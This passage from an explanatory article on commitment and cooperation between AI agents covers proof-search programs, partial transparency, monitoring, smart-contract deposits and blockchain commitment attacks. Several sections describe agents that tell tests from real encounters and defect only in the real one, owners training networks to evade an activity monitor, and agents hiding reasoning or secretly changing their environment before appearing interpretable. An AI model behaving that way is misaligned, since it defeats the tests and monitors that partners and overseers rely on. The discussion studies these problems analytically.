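       the other program is CUPOD(k):
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

When CupodTrollBot meets DUPOC, it searches for a proof that DUPOC is CUPOD. A sound system can't prove this because it is false, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates, whatever the search budget.

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, within its budget of *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. This requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If a short enough proof exists, both cooperate and get 2 each in the donation game. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine which outcome occurs.

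The two texts visibly differ, but to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, DUPOC must also rule out a mistaken proof that they are the same. A system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, including that DUPOC is CUPOD. A proof that the search fails would therefore also show that the system cannot prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than *k* symbols. The difficulty arises because CupodTrollBot uses a proof search. If it compared the two texts directly, a short calculation would show what it does.

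The match thus depends on an open question in logic. Con(*n*) is the statement that no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(*n*) for any particular *n*, since this takes only a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least *n*^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about *n* symbols are enough. If DUPOC can find the proof it needs, about *n* symbols must be enough.

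The unbounded version of PrudentBot avoids a similar problem by using a stronger proof system for one of its checks. This doesn't work for programs with limited budgets, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that only a larger budget would help. DUPOC would cooperate with CupodTrollBot if its budget were large enough compared with CupodTrollBot's. But a larger budget can't solve the problem when two programs must each prove that the other's search fails, because they can't both have the larger budget.

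Duclaux and colleagues' main set of twelve programs gives 78 pairings, counting each program against its own copy, and nine of them depend on questions of this kind. For two bounded PrudentBots, the answer determines whether each owner gets a payoff of 2 or 0.

### Programs from different designers

Agents from different developers first have to agree on what a published text means. Programs that search for proofs can already handle different programming languages, though Critch and colleagues expect this to be easier in languages designed for formal proofs, such as HOL and Coq. The contracts of Peters and Szentes need only a shared underlying language, because each contract can define the codes it uses for texts. Since every text has a code, a contract selects an action even if the other contract is nonsense.

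The meaning of messages between businesses also depends on convention. In Singh's example, a merchant who quotes a price to a customer is normally committed to selling at that price, while a broker who quotes a stock price to a trader is only giving information. An agent that applied the merchant's convention to stock quotes would rely on a commitment the broker had not made.

Programs may fail to cooperate even when they can interpret each other perfectly. DUPOC exploits CUPOD when their budgets are equal, although both look like reasonable ways to be cautious. Agents that use different kinds of commitment can also be incompatible. An exact-match program defects against any contribution schedule, and a rule that combines schedules cannot take a program as input.

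There is some evidence that compatible programs can emerge by selection. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of the eight programs whose equilibria they had computed, including a version of tit for tat. Programs with above-average payoffs became more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and tit for tat, because all three cooperate with each other.

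These results assume that the unproved searches fail. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. The mix of programs matters if new ones arrive later. Unconditional defectors would do well in a population of unconditional cooperators, and another of the eight programs exploits tit for tat. Against a population of DUPOCs, none of the eight earns more than DUPOC. But the simulations let unsuccessful programs die out, so they offer little guidance to two developers whose agents will meet only once.

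### Clauses that need a judge

Many useful commitments contain terms that no formula defines, as when a supplier promises "reasonable effort" to deliver on time. Singh discusses a similar standard in medicine. If a patient collapses with apparent heart failure, a nurse who gives the specified dose of the recommended drug has acted correctly, even if the patient dies. A cardiologist might have to consider more information before acting, so whether an act meets the standard can depend on who performs it.

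One way to make such a clause machine-readable is to replace it with a measurable requirement, such as giving the drug within five minutes. A program can check this requirement, but a careless act will sometimes satisfy it and a sensible one will sometimes violate it. It also gives the debtor a reason to aim at the measurement instead of the clause's purpose.

Alternatively, the clause can name somebody to decide whether the condition is met. Software can check the condition in "Row pays if the arbitrator rules that Column made a reasonable effort", because the ruling is an observable event. But the arbitrator still has to judge what counts as a reasonable effort, because the formal language doesn't define it. The ruling also comes after Column has acted, so it can determine a later payment or penalty but not what Row does at the same time as Column.

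Language-model agents can work with conditions written in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older multi-agent systems, whose norms were explicit and machine-readable, with language-model agents, whose norms are rarely written in formal logic. Ordinary language lets agents make commitments that would be hard to formalise, but two agents may read a term such as "reasonable effort" differently, and neither can prove in advance how the other will apply it.

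## Judging an agent from partial information

AI agents that meet in practice will rarely have each other's full program. They may know little about each other except that the same company made them, or that they belong to the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to cover every level of information, from full to none.

### A belief in place of a text

In the extended game, each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program that the other player could have submitted. The transparency map, written τ, is the rule that turns the submitted program into this belief. If Column submits *q*, Row's program receives τ(*q*) and picks its action based on that alone.

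If τ(*q*) always puts probability 1 on *q*, the game is the ordinary program game. If τ produces the same belief whichever program Column submits, Row's program receives no information about Column's program, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold rule to turn a program's belief into an action. The rule builds on an ordinary program such as DUPOC, which cooperates only after proving that the other program will. The threshold version adds up the probabilities of all the programs in the belief that DUPOC would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least *a*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its caution.

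Suppose the belief about the other agent is 50% DUPOC, 35% unconditional cooperator and 15% constant defector. DUPOC would cooperate with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 85%. The threshold version therefore cooperates if *a* is 0.8 and defects if *a* is 0.9.

The threshold version of DUPOC is exploitable, unlike DUPOC itself. If *a* is 0.8 and the other program turns out to be the constant defector, Row gets −1. The rule also assesses each candidate as if that candidate knew for certain whom it was facing. But the real opponent also receives only a belief, and it may defect because that belief is too vague.

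Row would still gain 1 by defecting after seeing the belief, so the threshold rule has to be a commitment, like the earlier programs. The rule can make cooperation worthwhile only if submitting a less cooperative program also changes the belief that the other program receives.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens when players can change their behaviour without changing that belief. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action, there is a substitute program that

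- produces the same belief for the other player's program as the original does, and
- takes the chosen action when it receives the belief in question.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the base game. In the donation game, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome. The theorem covers only players who each submit one definite program, not those who pick a program at random.

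The proof starts from any program equilibrium. Row could switch to a program that takes the best action against Column's current action and that Column's program can't distinguish from the original. Column's program would then receive the same belief and act as before, so Row would get its highest possible payoff against that action. But in an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching programs, so Row's original action must already have been a best response. The same argument applies to Column, so the two actions form an equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, every equilibrium of the base game is also the outcome of a program equilibrium, because players can submit programs that always take the equilibrium actions.

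In the donation game, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation in equilibria of this kind. If Row has undetectable deviations, it defects in every such equilibrium, and Column also defects to avoid getting −1. The argument about Row holds whether or not Column has undetectable deviations, so Column can't restore cooperation by making its own program completely transparent.

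Knowing only which model family an agent belongs to may be no better than knowing nothing. If the family includes one model that cooperates in a given situation and another that defects, a player can replace the first with the second, and the other side will see no difference.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

An agent that can't look inside another's program may still be able to run a black-box test, choosing the inputs and observing only what the program does with them. Suppose Column puts Row's program through 1,000 practice encounters and cooperates only if the program cooperates in all of them. As with simulations, a program that can tell practice from the real encounter could cooperate in practice and then defect. Its test results would match an honest program's, so this is an undetectable deviation, and more tests of the same kind won't expose it. Duclaux and colleagues conclude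 that testing can deter such behaviour only if a program can't distinguish the real encounter from a test.

Even occasional mistakes by the program would help the tester. Suppose a cheating program always recognises the real encounter but has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each test for it and defecting. It passes *n* tests with probability 0.95ⁿ. If Column defects after any failed test, the cheat's owner expects 3 × 0.95ⁿ in the donation game, while an honest program earns 2. Cheating earns about 2.1 with seven tests and 1.99 with eight, so it takes eight tests to deter it. If the program never mistakes a test for the real encounter, no number of tests will deter cheating.

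Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, is already a practical problem. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering of the model's internal activity was more effective than complex methods. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

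### Eight programs and two kinds of signal

Between full transparency and undetectable deviations, the theorem doesn't say how much information is enough. Duclaux and colleagues explored this with the donation game and the same eight programs as in their population simulations. Besides the unconditional cooperator, the constant defector, DUPOC and CUPOD, these include four that run the program they face against simple opponents:

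- **TitForTatBot** does what the other program does against an unconditional cooperator.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what the other program does against a constant defector.
- **OBot** cooperates only if the other program cooperates with both of those opponents.
- **EBot** defects against any program that cooperates with a constant defector. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with an unconditional cooperator or, failing that, with a program that copies them.

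Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and each gets 2. In the second, both always defect and each gets 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player submits the unconditional cooperator with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. In this equilibrium, both cooperate in 11 out of 18 encounters on average, and each player's expected payoff is 1.5.

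To reduce transparency, Duclaux and colleagues spread the belief over programs that resemble the submitted one. They measured the distance between two programs in two ways. For behavioural signals, it is how many of the eight opponents the two programs treat differently. For syntactic signals, it is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger structure. A candidate at distance *d* from the submitted program receives a probability proportional to exp(−*d*/*T*), so a small *T* concentrates the belief on the submitted program and a large *T* spreads it almost evenly.

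For example, DUPOC behaves differently from TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPOD against two opponents each, and differently from the other programs against more than two. With behavioural signals and *T* = 1, an observer of a player who submits DUPOC assigns a probability of about 67% to DUPOC, 9% to each of those three, and 5% to the remaining four together. DUPOC cooperates with its own copy, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator, which together have a probability of 77%. Two threshold versions of DUPOC would therefore cooperate if *a* is 0.7 and defect if it is 0.8, even though each correctly considers DUPOC by far the most likely program for the other.

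The transparency level puts both kinds of signal on a common scale. If all eight programs are equally likely, identifying one takes three bits of information, or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The transparency level is the fraction of this uncertainty that a single random draw from the belief removes on average. It is 0 if the draw reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the program.

Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria and repeated their population simulations at 101 transparency levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

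| Caution *a* | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and *a* = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, where a draw removes a little over 1.4 of the three bits, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium outcome, and every simulated population reaches it. The same happened at the other caution levels. Mutual defection always remains an equilibrium, but no simulated population ended there once full cooperation was possible.

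More cautious programs need better information. At *a* = 1 they need full transparency, because with anything less every program remains possible, including the constant defector. Signals about code structure are enough at lower transparency than signals about behaviour when *a* is 0.7 or less, but the reverse holds when *a* is 0.8 or 0.9.

Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of transparency with behavioural signals, such as 0.34 to 0.37 at *a* = 0.9. There the populations cycled among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

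### How far the results depend on the programs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs, though only under full transparency. The equilibria fell into three groups with the same rates of cooperation each time. Selection was slightly less reliable with ten programs, where 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of the added programs cooperates with everybody except DUPOC. A constant defector earns 3 from this program and DUPOC earns 0, so the program helps defectors survive. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and one other program, all populations cooperated again.

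These checks don't cover the thresholds in the table, which come from the original eight programs. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that certain unproved searches fail. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but for cautious programs it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

The choice of the threshold rule may matter even more. At every transparency level above 0, each of the eight programs produces a slightly different belief, so every deviation is detectable. Yet at a level of 0.01, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome for all the caution levels in the table, because the threshold programs only add up probabilities and so miss these small differences. A program could instead cooperate only when it receives exactly the belief its own copy would produce. This would be the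 exact-match program again, and it could sustain cooperation even at 0.01. It would also be at least as fragile as the original, since any random error in the signal would stop it from cooperating. The thresholds therefore show how clear a signal has to be for programs that take it at face value, not the minimum information that every kind of cooperation needs.

Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency generally favours cooperation. Transparency can expose deviations, but it also changes every program's input and so may change what the program does. More cooperation is also not always desirable, since agents may cooperate at the expense of third parties.

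### Cooperating with similar agents

A signal can be much simpler than a list of probabilities. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study agents that see only one number, which measures how different their policies are. Each policy is a rule that turns this number into an action. The number could come from a mediator who wants to enable cooperation, or from evidence such as a shared code base.

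In their main example, which is the donation game with 1 added to every payoff, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the difference it sees is at most that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the error is at most 1, so both always cooperate.

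Suppose Row lowers its threshold by a small amount *s*. Column's program now sees a gap of *s* and cooperates with probability 1 − *s*. Row's program sees the same gap and also has a stricter threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2*s*. In the donation game, Row then expects

3(1 − *s*) − (1 − 2*s*) = 2 − *s*,

which is less than the 2 it had before. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because Row already cooperates all the time and a gap only makes Column cooperate less. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

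Lowering the threshold reduces Row's cooperation twice as fast as Column's, so Row is deterred only if Column's cooperation is valuable enough. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by *b*, Row's payoff becomes *b* − 1 − *s*(*b* − 2), and lowering the threshold benefits Row whenever *b* is less than 2. With perfect information, any *b* above 1 is enough to deter Row.

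Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, such agents can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows for two players. Their proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit the expected policies and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes the other player when it receives a 1. The agents need only this single bit, but whoever supplies it must compare the submitted policies with the expected ones, as an exact-match program does.

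More natural measures of difference rule out many of these equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which the effects of the two players' actions add up, as in the donation game. They assume that the measure treats both players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than a copy of it does, and that a very large difference gives no information about what a policy does. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise the player with the lower payoff could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This excludes unequal outcomes like the split of 2.5 and 0.5, which removes much of the conflict over which equilibrium to choose.

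Learning to cooperate this way is harder than the theory suggests. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation yields −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. All 26 pairs started from random settings and ended up at or near mutual defection. If the other network doesn't yet reward similarity, the best response is to defect, so training doesn't move either network toward cooperation.

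The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against both its own copy and random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After the same mutual training, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 pairs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from defection to cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully before the mutual training, which undid part of what they had learned. Later experiments have also given similarity scores to language models.

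A similarity score is useful only if it measures how similarly the agents make the decision at hand. Two copies of one language model may have identical weights but opposite instructions from their owners. A score based on the weights would be the highest possible, and either owner could change the instructions without affecting it.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) starts from the players' expectations instead of a published program or a score. Players are translucent if a change of plan may show, as when a person's face gives away a lie. Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate, but thinks that if Row decided to defect, Column would notice with probability *q* and defect too. Row then expects 3(1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when *q* is 1/3 or more. This needs no commitment device, but it depends on Row's belief about whether Column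 would notice. With a transparency map, the rules of the game determine whether a deviation shows, whereas a translucent player can be wrong about it. If Column wouldn't in fact notice, Row has passed up a payoff of 3 by cooperating.

### What one agent can read in another's network

How transparent agents built on neural networks could be to each other depends largely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks. A complete account of a network's mechanisms would be the closest thing to a readable program, but researchers at two leading companies have moved away from seeking one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's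 team, which used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks' mechanisms, now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

An agent could instead read what the other agent writes, including its written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less informative, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods that directly inspect a model's internal activity have become more urgent.

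Some of these methods already give partial readings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents midway through its computation. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. With such a tool, an agent might see that its partner is representing the idea of a test or a betrayal. But this would be evidence about one computation, and wouldn't establish what the partner does on other inputs, as DUPOC's proof does for a short program.

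Two agents would also have to agree on how to interpret a model's internals. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the concepts inside the same model in 2024 and 2025 got different results. A component that researchers had labelled "God" could also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. If a commitment depended on such a label, the parties could disagree about whether its condition had been met.

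Work by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, gives more cause for optimism. Cammarata examined individual neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function. Mowshowitz considers this an important finding but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. A conditional commitment requires predicting whether the whole network will cooperate, and knowing what most of its parts do is not yet enough for that.

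Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, argues that being able to interpret an agent's decisions doesn't mean being able to verify what it will do in a particular bargain, especially when one agent is much more capable than the other or has reasons to deceive it. Researchers have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but still can't reproduce most of its behavior. An agent might also secretly change something in its environment and then rebuild itself to be easy to interpret, and inspecting the agent alone wouldn't reveal the change.

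Leskelä also suggests that agents could rely on each other's knowledge. Suppose A can read B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their shared history. A and C could then verify agreements through B, even though they can't read each other. This requires B to be honest with both, and Leskelä regards the idea as a rough sketch.

An agent can use the threshold rule to act on imperfect readings. Suppose Row thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. A monitor that reads the partner's internal activity raises an alarm for 90% of networks about to defect and 5% of those about to cooperate. If the monitor raises no alarm, the probability that the partner will cooperate is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90.5%. Row then cooperates if its threshold is 0.9 and defects if its threshold is 0.95.

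This calculation treats the partner as a random draw from the networks used to measure the error rates. A strategic owner could instead keep training a network until it defects without setting off the alarm, and the 90% would no longer apply. A monitor can therefore support cooperation only if evading it is difficult or not worth the gain from defecting. Even then, the inspecting agent needs separate proof that the network it inspected is the one that will act.

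## Making a published commitment binding

Even if Row can read Column's program and prove that it will cooperate, Row can rely on that proof only if Column runs the program and takes the action it selects. If the commitment depends on an event such as a delivery, someone also has to establish whether the event occurred. And unless a breach is impossible, Column has to lose more from it than it gains. A device that solves one of these problems often doesn't solve the others. A legal contract, for example, can make a breach expensive but doesn't show which program Column runs.

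*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats commitment devices as one kind of agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with each other. Examples include legal contracts, escrow (in which a third party holds money until the parties meet a condition), and assurance contracts such as Kickstarter campaigns, which collect pledges only if enough people make them. The paper also describes a hypothetical future in which agents that run AI companies commit not to build systems above some level of capability without safeguards, so long as the others do the same.

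Putting the commitment device outside the agent has a practical advantage. Chan and colleagues point out that if a commitment consists only of a change to an agent's weights, the user can shut the agent down before it acts. If someone else holds a deposit, the user can't get it back by shutting down the agent.

### A deposit in the donation game

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep and check together, so no single party controls it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Everyone can read the code, and its author normally can't change it after publication.

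Suppose Row and Column each pay 1.5 into a smart contract. The contract returns the deposit of a player who cooperates and destroys the deposit of a player who defects. The donation game then has these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |

If Column cooperates, Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore Row's dominant action. Any deposit larger than 1, the gain from defecting, has this effect.

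Row has no reason to make a deposit alone, since Column would then defect and Row would get −1. The contract can remove this risk by taking effect only if both deposits arrive before a deadline, and otherwise returning the money. If Column doesn't pay, both players defect and Row gets 0 whether or not it paid. If Column pays, Row gets 2 by paying and 0 by staying out. Row therefore never loses by making the deposit. Each deposit is a conditional commitment whose condition the contract can check on its own ledger, so neither player has to analyse the other's program.

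The deposit must exceed the largest gain from defecting, which the parties may not know in advance. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that monitoring and penalties work badly when rare payoffs are very large, and cites a $20 million loss from such an imbalance.

### When the contract cannot observe the action

So far, the contract has had a record of who defected. But a smart contract can read only what is on its ledger, and many agreements concern facts that are not recorded there. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about a building's appearance. They write that smart contracts are inapplicable without a reliable digital source for such facts.

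Asking the players what happened doesn't solve the problem. If the contract relies on each player's report about itself, both will report that they cooperated. If it relies on Row's report about Column and pays Column's forfeited deposit to Row, Row gains 1.5 by falsely reporting a defection. Destroying the deposit removes that gain, but Row could still demand money from Column in return for an honest report.

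The contract could instead rely on an oracle, a service that supplies facts from outside the ledger. Suppose the oracle is wrong with probability γ, whatever the player did. A cooperator then loses its deposit *D* with probability γ and a defector with probability 1 − γ. Defecting gains 1 but raises the expected loss by (1 − 2γ)*D*, so the deposit deters it only if

*D* > 1/(1 − 2γ).

With an error rate of 10%, the deposit must be more than 1.25, and each cooperator loses at least 0.125 on average through mistaken rulings. With an error rate of 40%, the deposit must be more than 5. Two cooperators then lose at least 2 each on average, which is everything they gain by cooperating. If the oracle is wrong at least half the time, no deposit is large enough.

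In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) analyse an escrow contract for trade that uses an oracle to settle disputes. The buyer pays the price into the contract and the seller sends the item. A buyer who disputes the delivery must add a deposit, and the seller can then give up or add a deposit too. The contract consults the oracle only if the seller adds one, so honest traders, who have no disputes, never need it. The party the oracle rules for gets its deposit back along with the price. If the deposit equals the price, cheating costs a party at least 1 − 2γ times the price, where γ is the oracle's error rate, so honest trade is stable as long as the oracle is right more than half the time.

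For digital goods, the contract can do some of the checking itself. The seller first publishes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The contract later computes the hash of the delivered file and compares it with the published one. A match shows that the buyer received the file the seller hashed, but not that the file is what the seller said it was.

### Contracts that make the payment themselves

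If the promised action is a payment on the ledger, the contract can make the payment itself, so no one has to observe whether the player did. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) proposes this for joint investments. Each player publishes a rule that states how much it will invest for every combination of the others' investments, and deposits the most it might have to invest. A coordinating contract finds a set of investments that fits all the rules, makes the payments and returns the unused money.

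The rules closely resemble the contribution schedules described earlier. For public goods, Gudmundsson and Hougaard favour investing the average of what the others invest, rounded down. Suppose four players can each invest any whole number up to 10. If they all follow this rule, they can all invest 10. But if one player never invests, the average falls for each of the other three. Applying the rule repeatedly then takes their investments from 10 to 6, 4, 2, 1 and finally 0, so the player who refused to invest gets nothing from them.

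If the investors rounded up instead, the three of them would go from 10 to 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and then stay at 2, while the fourth player benefited without investing. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call a rule safe if its owner always gets at least the payoff they could have guaranteed alone. Matching the average rounded down is safe in all their public-good games. Copying the other player is safe in the donation game because the payoff is either 2 or 0.

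Everyone's rules are also satisfied if no one invests, so the contract needs a way to choose between outcomes. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by their favorite among the outcomes that satisfy it, and count the rules as an equilibrium only if all players have the same favorite. If no player's investment ever falls as the others' rise, a contract can select the highest investments that satisfy all the rules, as with contribution schedules.

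### Committing first on a shared ledger

A public ledger makes commitments visible and hard to withdraw, which also helps the player who commits first dictate terms. Suppose Row is the first to publish a contract in the donation game. It commits to cooperate with probability 0.35 if Column commits to cooperate with certainty, and to defect otherwise. Column expects 3 × 0.35 − 1 = 0.05 if it accepts and at most 0 if it refuses, so it accepts, and Row expects 3 − 0.35 = 2.65. Row gets almost all of the gains, and the players' expected total is 2.70, compared with 4 under full cooperation.

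*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to rule out some of its own later moves. The first contract can rule out different moves depending on which contracts the other players publish afterwards. The chance to go first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can publish a contract that commits it to nothing.

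Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the danger with two agents, one that has a coin and one that can start a nuclear war. The second agent can threaten war unless it gets the coin, but nobody would believe the threat because the war would destroy both agents. If the second agent can first publish a contract that automatically starts the war if the first agent refuses, the first agent hands over the coin.

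A less dramatic case comes from currency trading on blockchains. Traders there wait for a block producer, the computer whose turn it is to add the next batch of transactions to the ledger. In Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, the upcoming producers are like popsicle vendors along a boardwalk. A popsicle is worth 1 to a customer at the first stall, but each further stall reduces the customer's benefit by, say, 10%. Without contracts, the first vendor can charge only 0.1, because a free popsicle at the second stall would be worth 0.9. But suppose the first vendor publishes this contract before anyone else commits:

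- If any other vendor commits to a price below 1, the first vendor's popsicles are free.
- If every other vendor commits to a price of 1, and the customer commits to buying at the first stall and making a side payment of 1, the first vendor accepts.
- In all other cases, the first vendor charges 1.

A vendor who undercuts the price gains nothing, since the customer will then take the free popsicle at the first stall, so the other vendors may as well charge 1. With no cheaper option for the customer, the first vendor takes the full value of 1, and the customer gets 0 instead of 0.9.

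The attack requires the first vendor's contract to read everyone else's commitments. It also requires the other vendors to go along with it. Because they get 0 either way, Landis and Schwartzbach suggested that the first vendor could add a small bribe. They considered the attack infeasible on the blockchains of 2024, partly because contracts there could use only limited instructions. They did not propose a defence, but published the attack in the hope that others would find one.

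Committing first depends on more than speed. Sun and colleagues note that whoever orders the transactions can see pending ones and insert its own ahead of them. They also expect agents to try to block rivals' commitments from arriving. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) assumes that the attacker commits first and leaves open what would happen if all participants could make such commitments.

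Sometimes a third party loses. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers auctions in which users bid for space in the next block. In one example, three users compete for two places, and they value a place at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Normally the two highest bidders pay about 1/4 each. But the user with the lowest valuation can commit to bidding slightly more than 1/2, which is more than a place is worth to it, unless the others bid almost nothing and accept a lottery for the second place. The other two do better by complying. The user who made the commitment then gets a place almost for free, and the block producer's income falls from about 1/2 to nearly zero. Such attacks work when the highest valuations are not too far above the middle ones.

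One defence is to choose rules that players can't exploit with such commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can publish contracts, regardless of the order in which they do so. The escrow contract with the oracle is resilient, but a version of the fingerprint-based one is not. Suppose a file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the buyer's deposit is 30. The seller commits to sending a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who gives in gets the file but loses the deposit, which leaves 100 − 60 − 30 = 10, compared with 0 for refusing.

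The seller gains nothing from this, so the attack depends on a seller who prefers to harm the buyer when the seller loses nothing by it. In the other escrow contract, a seller who provokes a false dispute could lose it, because the oracle sometimes makes mistakes.

A computer can quickly test for resilience when there are two players who see all of each other's moves, but the general problem is intractable. Giving potential victims their own contracts may not help. In a three-player example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player can defuse another's threat with a counter-threat, but only by committing before the threatening player does.

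### Proving which model ran

A smart contract's published code is the code that runs, because the computers on the network all run it and compare results. A large AI model is too big to run this way, so it has to run elsewhere, and other agents need evidence that the promised model produced the answer. Sun and colleagues consider having a trusted intermediary inspect the model and vouch for it, but an agent could bribe the intermediary, and no other agent would have proof of the deception.

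Hardware attestation relies on the chip instead. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. Another agent can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published program's. If the manufacturer is honest and nobody has tampered with the chip or stolen its key, this proves that the chip loaded the published program. It doesn't prove what the program will do, whether its inputs are true, or whether its owner will carry out the decision. Since the program runs normally, attestation takes much less computing power than a mathematical proof of the whole computation.

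A zero-knowledge proof of inference is such a mathematical proof, and it removes the need to trust the chip. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it can then supply a proof that the model with this fingerprint produces this output from this input, without revealing the weights. The system proves each layer of the network separately and uses a chain of fingerprints to guarantee that each layer starts from the previous layer's result. For a 32-layer network, the chance that a false answer passes all the checks is about 3 in 10³⁷.

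Row could use such a system to prove that its network answered "cooperate" after reading Column's program. A smart contract could accept only actions with a valid proof, so Row couldn't substitute its own choice. If the network's answers are partly random, the proof must also cover the random numbers, or Row could rerun the network until it answered "defect".

However, the proof covers only that one run. Before choosing its program, Column wants to know how Row's network would respond to each alternative, which would require either a separate proof for every alternative or a much better understanding of the network's internals. Wang's system also doesn't verify how the provider trained the model.

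The main obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. Wang projects that proving one pass through GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes on a graphics processor, or about two minutes with 12 processors. *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report the following times for larger models and other proof systems.

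| Model | Proof system | Time | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
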